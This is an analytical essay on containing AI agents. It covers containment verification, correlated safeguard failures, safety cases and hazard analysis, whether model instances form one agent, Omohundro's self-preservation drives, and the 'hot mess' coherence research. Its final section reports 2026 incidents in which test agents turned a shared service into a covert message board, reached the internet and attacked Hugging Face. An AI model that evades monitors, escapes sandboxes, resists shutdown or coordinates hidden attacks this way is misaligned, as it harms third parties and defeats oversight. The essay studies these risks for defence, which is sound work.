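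OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that it opened to some Daybreak Red customers in November 2026. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* reports that OpenAI trained the model to stay within the targets a researcher has authorised. This training is an alignment measure and does not restrict the model's access, so it would not stop the model if it tried to attack the wrong target.

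Limits on users also assume that attackers cannot get a similar model elsewhere. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers complain the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage. Their opponents can remove the safeguards from models with published weights. If those models are nearly as good as Astra, the restriction slows defenders more than attackers. The argument is weaker if Astra is far ahead, though that may change within months as other models improve.

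OpenAI is trying to expand the approved group. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. This may well be worth doing, but a larger group is more likely to include an attacker approved by mistake. If one approval in a thousand is wrong, a group of 20 testers will probably contain no attacker, while a group of 5,000 will contain about five.

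Approving a user does not limit the number of agents, because one approved user may be able to start a thousand. If the agents cooperate, the risk depends on their combined permissions. If they have no contact but share a login that allows too much, a flaw in their shared model may lead many of them to misuse the excess permissions.

### Proving that the boundary holds

Most agents act through a framework, the software that identifies the action in the model's output and carries it out. This software is ordinary code, so engineers can prove properties of it that nobody can prove of a large neural network. Moon and Varshney call their version of this approach containment verification.

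The proof assumes only that every action the model requests is of a type on a fixed list, with details such as a file path. The model may be a helpful assistant or a hostile superintelligence, and it may request any type of action on the list, with any details, at any time. Moon and Varshney call this a "havoc" assumption.

A safety policy Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*) is a statement that is true or false of each step, where *s* is the state of the framework, *a* is the action the model requests, *e* is the effect the framework produces, and *s′* is the state afterwards. For the billing agent, Π might be true if *e* is reading a file in the billing directory or "no effect", and false if *e* is reading any other file. The agent may request the payroll file, but the framework must respond by doing nothing.

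The proof has four parts:

1. Write down a simple abstract model of the container. Prove that every step it can take satisfies the policy, whichever action the AI requests.
2. Show that the framework's actual design starts in a state that matches the starting state of the abstract model.
3. Show that the abstract model can match every step of the design. It must be able to take a step with the same action, a matching effect and a matching state afterwards, and if its step is safe, the design's step must be safe too.
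4. Take any sequence of actions. By parts 2 and 3, the abstract model can follow the design from one step to the next forever. All its steps are safe by part 1, so all the design's steps are safe.

Testing could not establish this, because an agent that can choose among ten actions at each of 20 steps has 10^20 possible sequences, too many to try. The proof only has to cover what can happen in a single step to hold for sequences of any length. It also avoids the halting problem, for the same reason a sandbox does.

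Moon and Varshney tried this on PocketFlow, a very small framework whose interface has four kinds of action. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to prove that the framework reads files only inside its workspace, calls only approved tools, and stops after a set number of steps. Dafny checked each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

The proof applies to a deployed agent only if every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the checked interface. Moon and Varshney call this condition effect exclusivity, and sandboxes have to meet it too. If a tool has its own internet connection, the theorem is still correct but does not cover what the tool sends.

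The formal model also omits hardware faults, operating system bugs, timing, and interference between concurrent processes. It does not cover side channels, including the covert channels that worried Lampson, or the truth or quality of what the agent produces.

The value of the guarantee depends on the list of actions. If the list includes "run this command", with any command allowed, the proof rules out almost nothing, because commands can delete files, send data and start other programs. Many coding agents have such a tool. Developers could replace it with narrower tools, but the agent would lose every ability they forgot or chose not to include. Yampolskiy's AI, which could only pick from answers that people had written, is an extreme case of this trade-off.

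A proof can also cover the wrong policy. Moon and Varshney used language models to write the formal specifications and tested the method on two small agents. The second agent did not fit the template for the safety policy. When the language model could see the agent's code, it detected the mismatch and left part of the template empty. The policy for that part was then trivially true because it had nothing to apply to. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed three extra quality checks, although nothing limited the behaviour in question. Moon and Varshney report this problem and propose another check to catch it. Until such checks are reliable, a person has to read the policy and compare it with what the agent does.

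Moon and Varshney call their guarantee "universal" and a sandbox's guarantee "empirical". This distinction is fair for effects that pass through the checked interface, but something has to block the other routes, and in practice that will often be a sandbox. The universal guarantee may therefore depend on an empirical one, and they recommend using the two together.

Cooperation between agents is less of a problem here than for the other measures. The proof assumes nothing about where the actions come from, so a thousand cooperating agents are no harder to contain than one, provided they submit their actions one at a time to a single checked framework. If each agent has its own copy of the framework, the guarantee covers each copy separately and does not cap the total across copies. A flaw that all the agents share does not get them past the boundary, but a mistake in the policy affects every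 copy.

| Measure | Adversary it suits | One agent | Many cooperating instances | Many instances with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxing | Hostile program without a usable flaw in the sandbox | Holds until the agent finds a flaw | Must cover everything the agents can exchange | One template error opens every sandbox |
| Monitoring | Agent whose harmful actions are recognisable | Works if operators can stop the agent in time | Operators must judge the group's work | First alarm can protect the rest, unless the monitor has the same flaw |
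| Access restriction | Untrusted user, or agent that cannot widen its own permissions | Limits harm to what the permissions allow | Agents can combine their permissions | Every copy has the same excess permission |
| Verification | Any agent that acts only through the checked interface | Policy holds for every sequence of actions | Limits on totals need one shared gate | Policy errors repeat in every copy |

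### When safeguards fail together

A company can use several measures at once and hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose the billing company has a sandbox, a monitor and a human check before release, and each fails to stop a dangerous action one time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one time in a million.

Now suppose all three depend on one list of sensitive systems. The sandbox blocks access to the systems on the list, the monitor raises an alarm about them, and the human reviewer looks closely at any change that affects them. If somebody forgets to add payroll to the list, none of the three measures protects it. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards, or affects several instances, at once.

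If a tenth of each layer's failures come from the shared list, the list defeats all three layers with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each layer's other failures have probability 0.009, and they coincide across all three layers with probability 0.009³, or about 0.0000007. In total, the three layers fail together with probability just over 0.001, or about once in 1,000 times. The company's estimate of once in a million was too low by a factor of about a thousand.

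Adding a fourth layer that uses the same list hardly helps. If the layers failed independently, the joint failure rate would fall to one in 100 million, but the real rate stays at about one in 1,000. To get within a factor of two of the original one in a million, the company would have to reduce the shared portion from a tenth of the failures to about one in 10,000. Giving one of the layers a separate list, made by somebody else, would work better. The tenth is only an illustration, and the share might be much higher if the safeguards all run on the same model.

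Copying an agent raises a similar problem. Suppose a fault makes the agent delete a customer's record in one run out of 1,000, and the company starts 1,000 runs. If the runs fail independently, the chance that none fails is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. If the fault instead depends on something all the runs share, such as a strange date in the day's data, so that they either all fail or all succeed, the chance of any failure is only 0.1%.

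The expected number of failures is one in both cases. If the runs are independent, it is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. If they all fail together, there is a 0.001 chance of 1,000 failures, which also gives 1. Copying the agent in this way concentrates the harm without changing its average.

If each lost record costs $100 to restore, the expected cost is $100 whether the failures are independent or come from a shared fault. But suppose the company can restore only ten records a day and would go out of business if it lost several hundred. Independent failures are then no great threat, because the chance of ten or more in 1,000 runs is about one in ten million, while the shared fault has a one in 1,000 chance of destroying the company.

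Shared faults also make test results look better than they are. A company that sees no failures in 1,000 independent runs has some evidence that the agent is reliable, but if the runs would all fail together, it has learned little more than it would from a single run.

### Safety cases

Readers may not notice that a containment plan assumes its measures fail independently. Writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting, can make such assumptions explicit. Clymer and colleagues adapted the idea to advanced AI, noting that six industries in the UK present safety evidence in this form.

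In their method, the developers first describe everything they plan to deploy, including the people and ordinary software around the models. They list specific unacceptable outcomes, such as the weights leaving the company's servers. They must then justify their assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders cannot steal the weights. Next, they divide the deployment into subsystems, such as one agent and its monitor, and estimate the risk that each subsystem causes an unacceptable outcome by itself. Finally, they estimate the risk from interactions between subsystems.

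Separating the last two estimates is particularly useful here because it stops developers from presenting a test of one agent as evidence about a thousand. It also makes them state how the risks combine. If each of *n* subsystems independently causes a disaster with probability *p*, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 63% figure comes from this formula. Clymer and colleagues consider the formula too naive, partly because developers will react when they see a failed attempt.

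Suppose that the company catches 90% of serious attempts and the other 10% succeed. If nobody reacts, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. If the company instead shuts down all its agents as soon as it catches one attempt, the first attempt decides the outcome and the risk is 10%. (Some attempts may neither succeed nor get caught. The risk is then P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)], if the attempts are independent.)

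The shutdown policy assumes that the attempts come one after another. If 20 agents try at the same moment, the shutdown comes too late and the risk is 88% again. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to estimate what many systems could do together, as well as what each could do alone.

Clymer and colleagues also separate correlated failures from uncorrelated ones. A company can set up its deployment so that several AI systems would have to fail before anything terrible happened, just as a car can have independent brakes on each wheel so that one snapped cable does not cause a crash. It can then expand the deployment slowly and watch whether uncorrelated failures become more common. Correlated failures may come without such warning, so the company has to list the possible causes and argue that each is unlikely. Clymer and colleagues admit that it is difficult to know whether such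 a list is complete, and they rate one important argument of this type as only moderately strong.

### Hazards without a broken part

Hazard analysis starts from a loss the company wants to avoid and looks for ways the whole organisation could cause it, even if every part works as designed. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies three hazard analysis methods to coding agents inside an AI company. It models a generic developer from public documents rather than examining a real laboratory, so its findings are about published arrangements, and a company may have better ones it has not disclosed.

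The first method, which checks whether the published plans are complete, produced about 50 findings. The documents describe sandboxes, access controls and monitoring in some detail, but they are much vaguer about who decides what those measures should allow. They identify one controller who has the authority to expand a deployment, but nobody who can reduce it or pause or restrict the agents. An unnamed person may do this in practice, but nobody outside the company can check.

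The second method looks for commands that could be unsafe. In one example, the safety team orders an agent to stop, but only after it has produced something harmful. The order may be late because several people had to approve it, or because the warning was waiting in a queue. The monitor, the team and the stop command all worked, so testing each part separately would probably find nothing wrong.

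The third method examines how ordinary variations in the work can combine. In the model, one group sets the coding standards, sandbox configuration, review requirements and alarm thresholds. Under pressure to speed up work, they grant exceptions, remove monitoring rules that have not caught anything, and leave the review requirements unchanged as agents submit more code. Each decision may be reasonable by itself, but the safeguards weaken together. This is the shared cause from the first calculation, except that it develops over months. A new AI model can create a similar gap overnight if the company still uses a monitor adjusted for the old one.

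The safeguards can also become less independent of the agents. As agents write more of the company's tests and documentation, reviewers increasingly check the agents' new code against their earlier work. Reviewers may also read an agent's explanation of a change before the change itself. They are then more likely to check whether the code does what the agent claims than to ask whether the company needs the change.

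The study had no data from inside a company, so it could not show that any of this happens, and it does not estimate how likely the hazards are. Its third method assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately works against the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues instead evaluate control measures by assuming that some of the models and users follow the best harmful strategy available to them. A developer has reason to use both approaches, since a company can lose control of a hostile agent or stop paying attention to a harmless one.

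The study recommends that companies keep measuring whether their safeguards work. They could record how long it takes to act on an alarm, how much agent-written code each reviewer has to check, and the number and age of exceptions to the sandbox rules. The public would see only summaries, because the details might help an attacker, and an auditor would get the full figures in confidence.

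## Is an advanced AI system a single agent?

"The AI system" can mean the weights, an instance, an agent or a swarm. *The Artificial Self*, an essay on how AI systems model themselves, also considers a character that appears in many conversations, all the instances of a model running at one time, and a line of models such as successive versions of Claude. People rarely need to make such distinctions about each other, because a person's body, memory and character stay together.

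### A thousand instances and one memory store

Suppose the billing company runs 1,000 instances of one model. 900 work alone, each in its own sandbox. The other 100 can read and write a shared memory store, a folder of notes that remains after a task ends. One of the 100, instance 17, finds a password in the notes and uses it to open a payroll server unrelated to its task. An engineer ends the session and reports that "it has been contained".

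| What "it" could be | In the example | What "contained" would mean | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | One file, loaded on many servers | Nobody can copy the file or run it elsewhere | All 1,000 instances keep working |
| Instance | Number 17 | The engineer has ended one session | The password is still in the notes, where 99 agents can read it |
| Character | The trained assistant that all 1,000 instances present | No clear meaning | The same character in every new session |
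| Agent with memory and tools | Number 17, its logins and its notes | The session is over, the logins no longer work and the notes are clean | Other agents may have copied the password |
| Swarm | The 100 instances and their store | The company has stopped all 100 and frozen the store | 900 instances that might use such a password too |
| Whole deployment | All 1,000, their logins and the software that starts new ones | Nothing runs and nothing restarts | Any copy of the weights outside the company |

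The engineer's report is true of the instance but not of anything larger. The character is a special case because it has no files or network connections to restrict. A company can change the character only by training the model differently, which is alignment rather than containment.

Even a single instance is hard to identify. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses a taxonomy by David Chalmers, who points out that a company may process one step of a conversation in New York, the next in Texas and the third in California. Unplugging the Texas machine would not necessarily end the conversation. The company may also switch to a different model halfway through. Chalmers therefore identifies the individual with a "thread", a series of instances that each take over the conversation from the one before. Beckmann and Butlin, however, think a change of model breaks the continuity,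 because the internal information that a model carries from word to word does not reach its successor.

They are asking where a mind might be, though, and an engineer who wants to stop a task doesn't need to answer that question. A new instance that reads the old one's transcript can continue the work, whether or not it is the same individual, so the engineer has to deal with the transcript as well as the old instance. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes another proposal, which treats AI systems as artefacts and counts two of them as the same if they are equally trustworthy in the same contexts. This criterion would suit a company that has to decide whether an updated model needs new safety tests.

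The question also arises in law. *How to Count AIs* argues that a court must establish which AI caused a harm before it can hold anyone accountable, and that even a "single" agent often consists of several instances of several models.

The example also shows the difference between shared weights and shared memory, which people tend to confuse. The 1,000 instances form 499,500 pairs (1,000 × 999 / 2), and both instances in every pair have the same weights. Only 4,950 pairs (100 × 99 / 2), just under 1%, have a common memory. A flaw in the weights can therefore affect every pair, but only those 4,950 pairs can use the store to agree on anything.

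### Drives, goals and coherence

The "AI drives" thesis behind the early containment proposals comes from Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which uses the example of a chess-playing robot. Even without ill will or a fear of death, the robot has reasons to stop people from switching it off, to acquire more computing power, and to protect its goal. It wins no games while it is off, more computing power would improve its play, and it would win less chess if somebody gave it a different goal.

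Nick Bostrom generalised the argument and added better technology to the list of things that help with almost any final goal. He also pointed out that software that can easily copy itself may have little reason to preserve any one copy. If all 1,000 instances had the same lasting goal for the world, ending instance 17 would hardly hinder that goal, and the company would be right to treat the whole deployment as one adversary.

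This argument starts with an agent that already has a lasting goal. Many writers use coherence arguments to explain why capable systems would come to have one. Suppose an agent prefers plan A to plan B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each swap it prefers. Starting with A, it pays for C, then for B, then for A again. It has lost three dollars and has the plan it started with.

To avoid such losses, an agent has to rank its options without going in circles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if its preferences over gambles also meet a few other conditions, such as covering every pair of options, then it chooses as though it were maximising expected utility:

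EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*)

Here *p*(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes action *a*, *u*(*o*) measures how much the agent values that outcome, and the sum is over all outcomes. Training and competition penalise waste, so the most capable systems should come to resemble agents that maximise this sum.

This argument has gaps. An agent with no preference between two options can still avoid the trap, for example by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Also, any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can reward that exact sequence of actions, so the theorem predicts little unless we specify what the goals can be about.

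Copies raise a further difficulty. Suppose instance 17 pays a dollar to convert the invoices from one format to another, and instance 18 pays a dollar to convert them back. The company has lost two dollars, yet neither instance has inconsistent preferences. The preferences are circular only if the two instances count as a single agent, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. A defender can reply that the company does count them together, since it pays the bill, and will retrain the instances or appoint a coordinator to stop the waste. This seems right, and it means that much of the pressure towards unity comes from owners who want their agents to work together, and who can decide how unified to make them.

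*Utility Engineering* (2025) provides some experimental support for the single-agent view. It reports pairwise choices by 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models. Larger models were less often indifferent between options, and the probability that their preferences formed a cycle fell below 1% for the largest. A single utility function also predicted larger models' choices better.

This evidence shows how a model ranks outcomes when asked, but not whether an instance deep into a long task acts on the same ranking. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls a policy coherent if it stays the same when irrelevant details change and responds when relevant ones do. It cites work in which models' moral verdicts stayed the same when a story was reworded but flipped when researchers told it from another point of view. After testing nine frontier models in scenarios where they act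 as agents, it concludes that such agents lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment.

Researchers also have no established method for attributing goals to an agent, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out. In its case study, an agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal square. It did about equally well on altered grids of the same difficulty, and the researchers could decode a rough map and a multi-step plan from the model's internal activity. So an instance can be quite goal-directed in pursuing an assigned goal during a task, but Omohundro's argument requires a goal that outlasts the task.

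### Services instead of agents

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, rejected the assumption that advanced AI would be a single agent. He noted that the rational agent began as an idealised model of human decision makers, and that the AI systems people were building looked quite unlike minds. He proposed thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services. *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Superintelligent translation would count as a service, even though it requires a detailed understanding of history and engineering. People could still build agents, but Drexler called them "a class of service-providing products" and denied that progress needs them (quoted in *Comprehensive AI services*).

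If he is right, the product's design already provides part of the containment. The billing company could buy a service that gets one directory and two hours of computing time and returns a corrected program. The service would have no interests to protect beyond those two hours, and a thousand such jobs would not add up to a single agent.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that Drexler's report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The report gave the impression that people would train a separate model from scratch for each task. Services that run on one foundation model can all have the same flaw. Customers may also want something less bounded, such as an agent they can tell to earn money.

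Drexler's defenders can answer that a common model does not remove the limits on each job, and that people choose to buy and sell unbounded agents. Both points are fairly strong. The shared memory store is a harder problem for them. If each of the 100 instances works for two hours and leaves notes for the next, every job is bounded, but the project can go on for years. A company that wants the safety of services therefore has to limit what passes from one job to the next.

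### Characters and clones

A language model learns to continue text, and its developers then train it to continue conversations as a particular assistant would. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) describes the underlying model as a simulator that generates a set of characters "in superposition", meaning that several remain possible at once. As a symptom of this, *The Artificial Self* mentions that models claim to have made hidden choices when no such choice exists. In a guessing game, a model may say that it has thought of an animal. If the user asks for the answer twice from the same point in the conversation, the answer may be a cat the first time and a cow the second. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Anthropic discusses a similar view of its own model, Claude, as something like a character in a story that the AI generates.

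On this view, goals belong to the characters a model produces, not to its weights. The same weights can produce a conscientious bookkeeper in one conversation and a thief in another. A model of the adversary therefore has to allow for the character changing in the middle of a task, and tests of the usual character may reveal little about the one that replaces it.

The role-play view can sound more reassuring than it should, because the company loses control of its payroll file even if the instance that copies it is only playing a thief. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* also suggests that longer lives and persistent memory would narrow the gap between playing a role and having desires of one's own. If so, the 100 instances with a memory store would be more likely to have lasting goals than the 900 without one. Philosophers disagree about whether the characters are real or illusions, and *Chuck,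 Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that they are real. A company has to limit a character's access in either case.

Jan Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* takes its name from Pando, a clonal grove of about 47,000 aspen trunks in Utah. Whether Pando is one organism depends on whether one counts trunks or genomes. Kulveit argues that people who describe an AI as scheming or wanting to escape assume it is an individual in the way a human is, and that AI systems often do not fit this assumption.

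Omohundro's self-preservation drive depends on what a system counts as itself. *The Artificial Self* suggests that a system that identifies with its weights might try to prevent changes to them, while one that identifies with its character might try to get its conversations into the next model's training data. A collective might sacrifice individual instances. The essay also reports that telling a model to identify with something else can change its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal.

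Developers could use this to steer models towards boundaries that are easier to contain. For example, an instance that regards the end of its session as the normal end of its job has less reason to resist a shutdown. But the method relies on the model's account of itself, which *The Artificial Self* also found can shift with the assumptions of whoever is talking to the model. The paper reports that models generally prefer coherent identities. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* later added logical contradictions to the same identity descriptions and found that the resulting identities could still be stable.

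### General ability from many limited agents

Containment plans usually assume that the dangerous ability belongs to one model. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider the possibility that general intelligence first appears in a network of individually limited agents. In their example, agent A has to write a financial analysis. It asks agent B to search for news and company filings, agent C to extract the revenue figures, and agent D to run code that finds the trends. Agent A then writes the summary, completing a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

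A large enough network of this kind, which Tomašev and colleagues call a "patchwork AGI", might perform every task that people routinely perform. They expect economic pressure to favor such networks, since a company will not pay for the best available model when a cheap specialist is good enough. Nobody would have to design the network, people might not notice it, and testing the agents one by one would not reveal it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can solve but their individual members cannot, and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

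The containment plan has two levels. Each agent works in its own sandbox, and a larger sandbox surrounds the whole market in which the agents trade services, with gates on everything that enters or leaves. A command to stop an agent must also cancel work that the agent has delegated. If instance 17 has asked another agent to fetch a file, stopping instance 17 without cancelling the request leaves part of the task running.

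Tomašev and colleagues think a network of agents might be easier to govern than one powerful mind, because people can regulate transactions between agents more readily than the opaque reasoning inside a model. That is an advantage if people can read the transactions. But their plan also relies on several layers of defence whose failures are largely uncorrelated, and they note that the agents may be copies of one base model. They mention that copies would be less misaligned with each other, which helps when the agents work on a customer's report but is a drawback if the company expects one agent to report another's misconduct.

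### When does a swarm count as one actor?

Tomašev and colleagues compare networks of agents both to corporations, which can act as a unit, and to financial markets, in which large effects arise that nobody intended. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit offer a way to distinguish the two cases. On their account, an agent has representations of how things are, motivations about how things should be, and the capacity to process both and act on them. A group is an agent if it meets these conditions as a group and its attitudes are reasonably consistent.

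Consistency is harder for groups than one might expect. Suppose three agents must decide whether to install a fix, and they agree to do so if and only if the tests pass and payroll is unaffected.

| | Do the tests pass? | Is payroll unaffected? | Install the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

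Each agent's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority also refuses to install the fix. List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can always prevent this if it must answer every question, allow any consistent set of individual views, give each member equal weight and treat all the questions alike. To act as a single agent, a group must give up one of these requirements. For instance, it might vote only on the two conditions and derive the decision from the results.

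The 900 isolated instances fail List and Pettit's conditions, because nothing connects one instance's information or aims to another's. The 100 with the store may or may not meet them, depending on how they use it. If they only share tips about the code, they have common information but no common goal. If the store instead holds an overall goal, a list of open tasks and a rule for settling conflicting entries, and the agents take their tasks from the list, the group comes close to being an agent. It may remain one only until the afternoon's project is finished.

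The company could test whether the agents act as one by stopping one of them and seeing whether another takes over its task. It could correct a false entry about the software in the store and see whether the other agents change their plans. It could replace the overall goal and see whether all 100 switch to the new one. If the group passes these tests, the store and the rules for using it are a large part of the actor, and freezing the store may disrupt it more than stopping any ten instances. Anyone who wants to establish whether one actor or many broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 needs records that show whether the agents took over one another's tasks and changed course when shared information or goals changed.

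### How consistently do models fail?

Even a single instance of an AI system may not pursue a steady goal. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the hot mess theory of intelligence, which holds that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. He based this partly on a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), including Sohl-Dickstein, looked for the same pattern in language models' mistakes.

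They ran each model many times on the same task and split its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how much the results of different runs scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by error, so 0 means the model always makes the same mistake and 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

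Suppose two coding agents each face ten tests. The first always passes nine and fails the tenth. Its results never vary, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second has a 10% chance of failing each test on any run. Its average score on a test is 0.9, which gives a squared bias of 0.1² = 0.01 and a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Its error-incoherence is therefore 0.09 / (0.01 + 0.09) = 0.9. Both agents fail 10% of the tests on average, but running them several times and comparing the results would expose most of the second agent's mistakes and none of the first's.

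Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety-related attitudes, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They usually ran each question at least 30 times. They also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

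In all these settings, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions also take longer, so difficulty could have explained the pattern. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the runs on each science question at the median amount of reasoning, and the runs on each software task at the median number of actions. The longer runs were still clearly more incoherent, although accuracy was similar in both halves.

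Model size had a less regular effect. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more coherent on easy questions and somewhat less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In the optimiser experiment, bias fell faster than variance as the models grew, so larger models improved more at identifying the lowest point than at reaching it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues took 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question, averaged them in groups of up to 32, and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as statistical theory predicts. A larger reasoning budget also made errors slightly more coherent in most models. Averaging is of little use for irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer list to a stranger, because other runs cannot undo them.

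Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They still worried about systems that coherently pursue a goal their developers trained for but chose badly.

The LessWrong writer RobertM disputed much of this in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. He objected, among other things, that a model can score as highly incoherent while making almost no errors. On the software measure, an agent that passes a test with probability *p* has an error of 1 − *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so its error-incoherence is *p*. An agent that improves from 50% to 90% therefore scores as more incoherent, even though its failures drop from 50 to 10 per 100 runs. RobertM also read most of the results on model size as showing no change or greater coherence.

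In the comments on *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and the team revised its blog post. Another defended the paper, saying he expected measured trends in the components of error to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. He also argued that the method does not ignore deceptive systems, because a system that consistently brings about an unintended outcome would show up as bias. That is true only if it does so during the tests, since a model that answers every benchmark question correctly and misbehaves elsewhere contributes no error to the calculation.

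*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding that longer runs scatter more, which Hägele and colleagues consider their most robust result. A long chain of plausible reasoning may justify a wider range of answers than a short one. If so, the extra scatter would come from the questions, whichever model answered them. Comparing longer and shorter runs on the same question does not rule this out.

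The experiments are a poor guide to the goals of future systems. They tested models from the summer of 2025, which developers have since replaced several times, on tasks with a known right answer. They also measured variation between separate runs, and each run could still be single-minded. If a company ran 1,000 instances that each pursued a different strange goal with perfect persistence, the measured variation would be high even though every instance was as single-minded as Omohundro's robot.

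Training may also change the pattern. One commenter argued that a data centre full of AI geniuses would have to pursue long projects coherently to be of any use. The paper's defender answered this kind of objection by saying that developers train models to make fewer errors overall, which puts little direct pressure on the mix of bias and variance in the errors that remain. Both can be right, because future models may complete long projects reliably and still fail erratically when they fail.

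### Disunity without safety, copies without a plan

An advanced AI could be a "hot mess", behaving in inconsistent and self-undermining ways, and still be dangerous to people. Sohl-Dickstein describes humans in the same terms, and our incoherence has done little to protect other species from us. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* suggests asking how much influence a system exerts on its surroundings instead of how coherent it is. For a company with 1,000 instances, that means looking at what their logins can reach.

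Copies can also do damage together without coordinating. In the experiment in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and Perszyk, 2026), people and five AI models chose which goals to pursue. The people explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either exploited a single solution or performed surprisingly badly, and instances of the same model varied little. The 900 isolated instances could likewise all adopt the same bad shortcut on the same day, and this shared fault would concentrate the losses.

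This doesn't necessarily contradict the scatter that Hägele and colleagues found, because the tasks and the quantities measured were different. A company should probably expect its instances to fail alike on some tasks and erratically on others, without knowing in advance how they will fail on a given task.

Disunity still helps with containment, because erratic errors do not add up to a long project or adapt when engineers repair the damage. Backups, repeated runs and caps on spending work much better against accidents than against an opponent that learns from each failure. A company with good evidence that its instances have no lasting aims could reasonably spend more on these measures and less on guarding against deception.

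Instances of a model with the same weights do not necessarily share a plan. One instance can negotiate for a buyer while another negotiates for the seller, because each follows its own context. A common plan also requires the instances to divide the work, which is hard for identical copies that cannot communicate.

Suppose exactly one of 100 instances should restart a server. If they all reason alike from the same information, either all of them restart it or none does. They could each act at random, but even with the best probability, one in 100, the chance that exactly one acts is 100 × 0.01 × 0.99^99, or about 37%. Numbering the instances would solve the problem if they all settled on the same rule, such as "number 1 restarts the server".

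Some forms of cooperation need no messages. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high merely by observing the market. Copies of a system can cooperate this way more easily because each can expect the others to reason as it does. Isolation is therefore not proof of independence, especially when a joint action works best if every copy does the same thing, such as keeping prices high or refusing an order.

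The memory store makes a large difference, however, when a plan requires agents to take different roles. Once one agent writes "I am restarting the server", the other 99 know that role is taken. A company that fears a common plan should therefore look at what its instances can read and write in common, including public signals such as prices, before it counts how many of them run from one file.

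## What did the unauthorised actions of AI agents in 2026 show?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents built a shared memory store much like the one in the billing example. OpenAI had put tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes to test how well its models could hack. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, the online hub for AI models. Anthropic, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also reported agents that acted on real systems without permission during tests. Readers of these reports disagree about whether OpenAI's agents formed a "swarm", whether they went "rogue", and whether ordinary security would have stopped them.

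### From a missing file to Hugging Face

Two detailed accounts of the Hugging Face incident came out on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accompanies a longer technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They went through more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts.

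The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, the agent has to use a specified software flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the full ability of its models. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

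The trouble began two months earlier, in training. On 8 May an agent without internet access was given a spreadsheet task that depended on online files. Four days later another agent, which was missing a different file, left a note requesting it in a shared service that agents used to install software. Other agents found the note and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May agents had also used the service to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this at the time.

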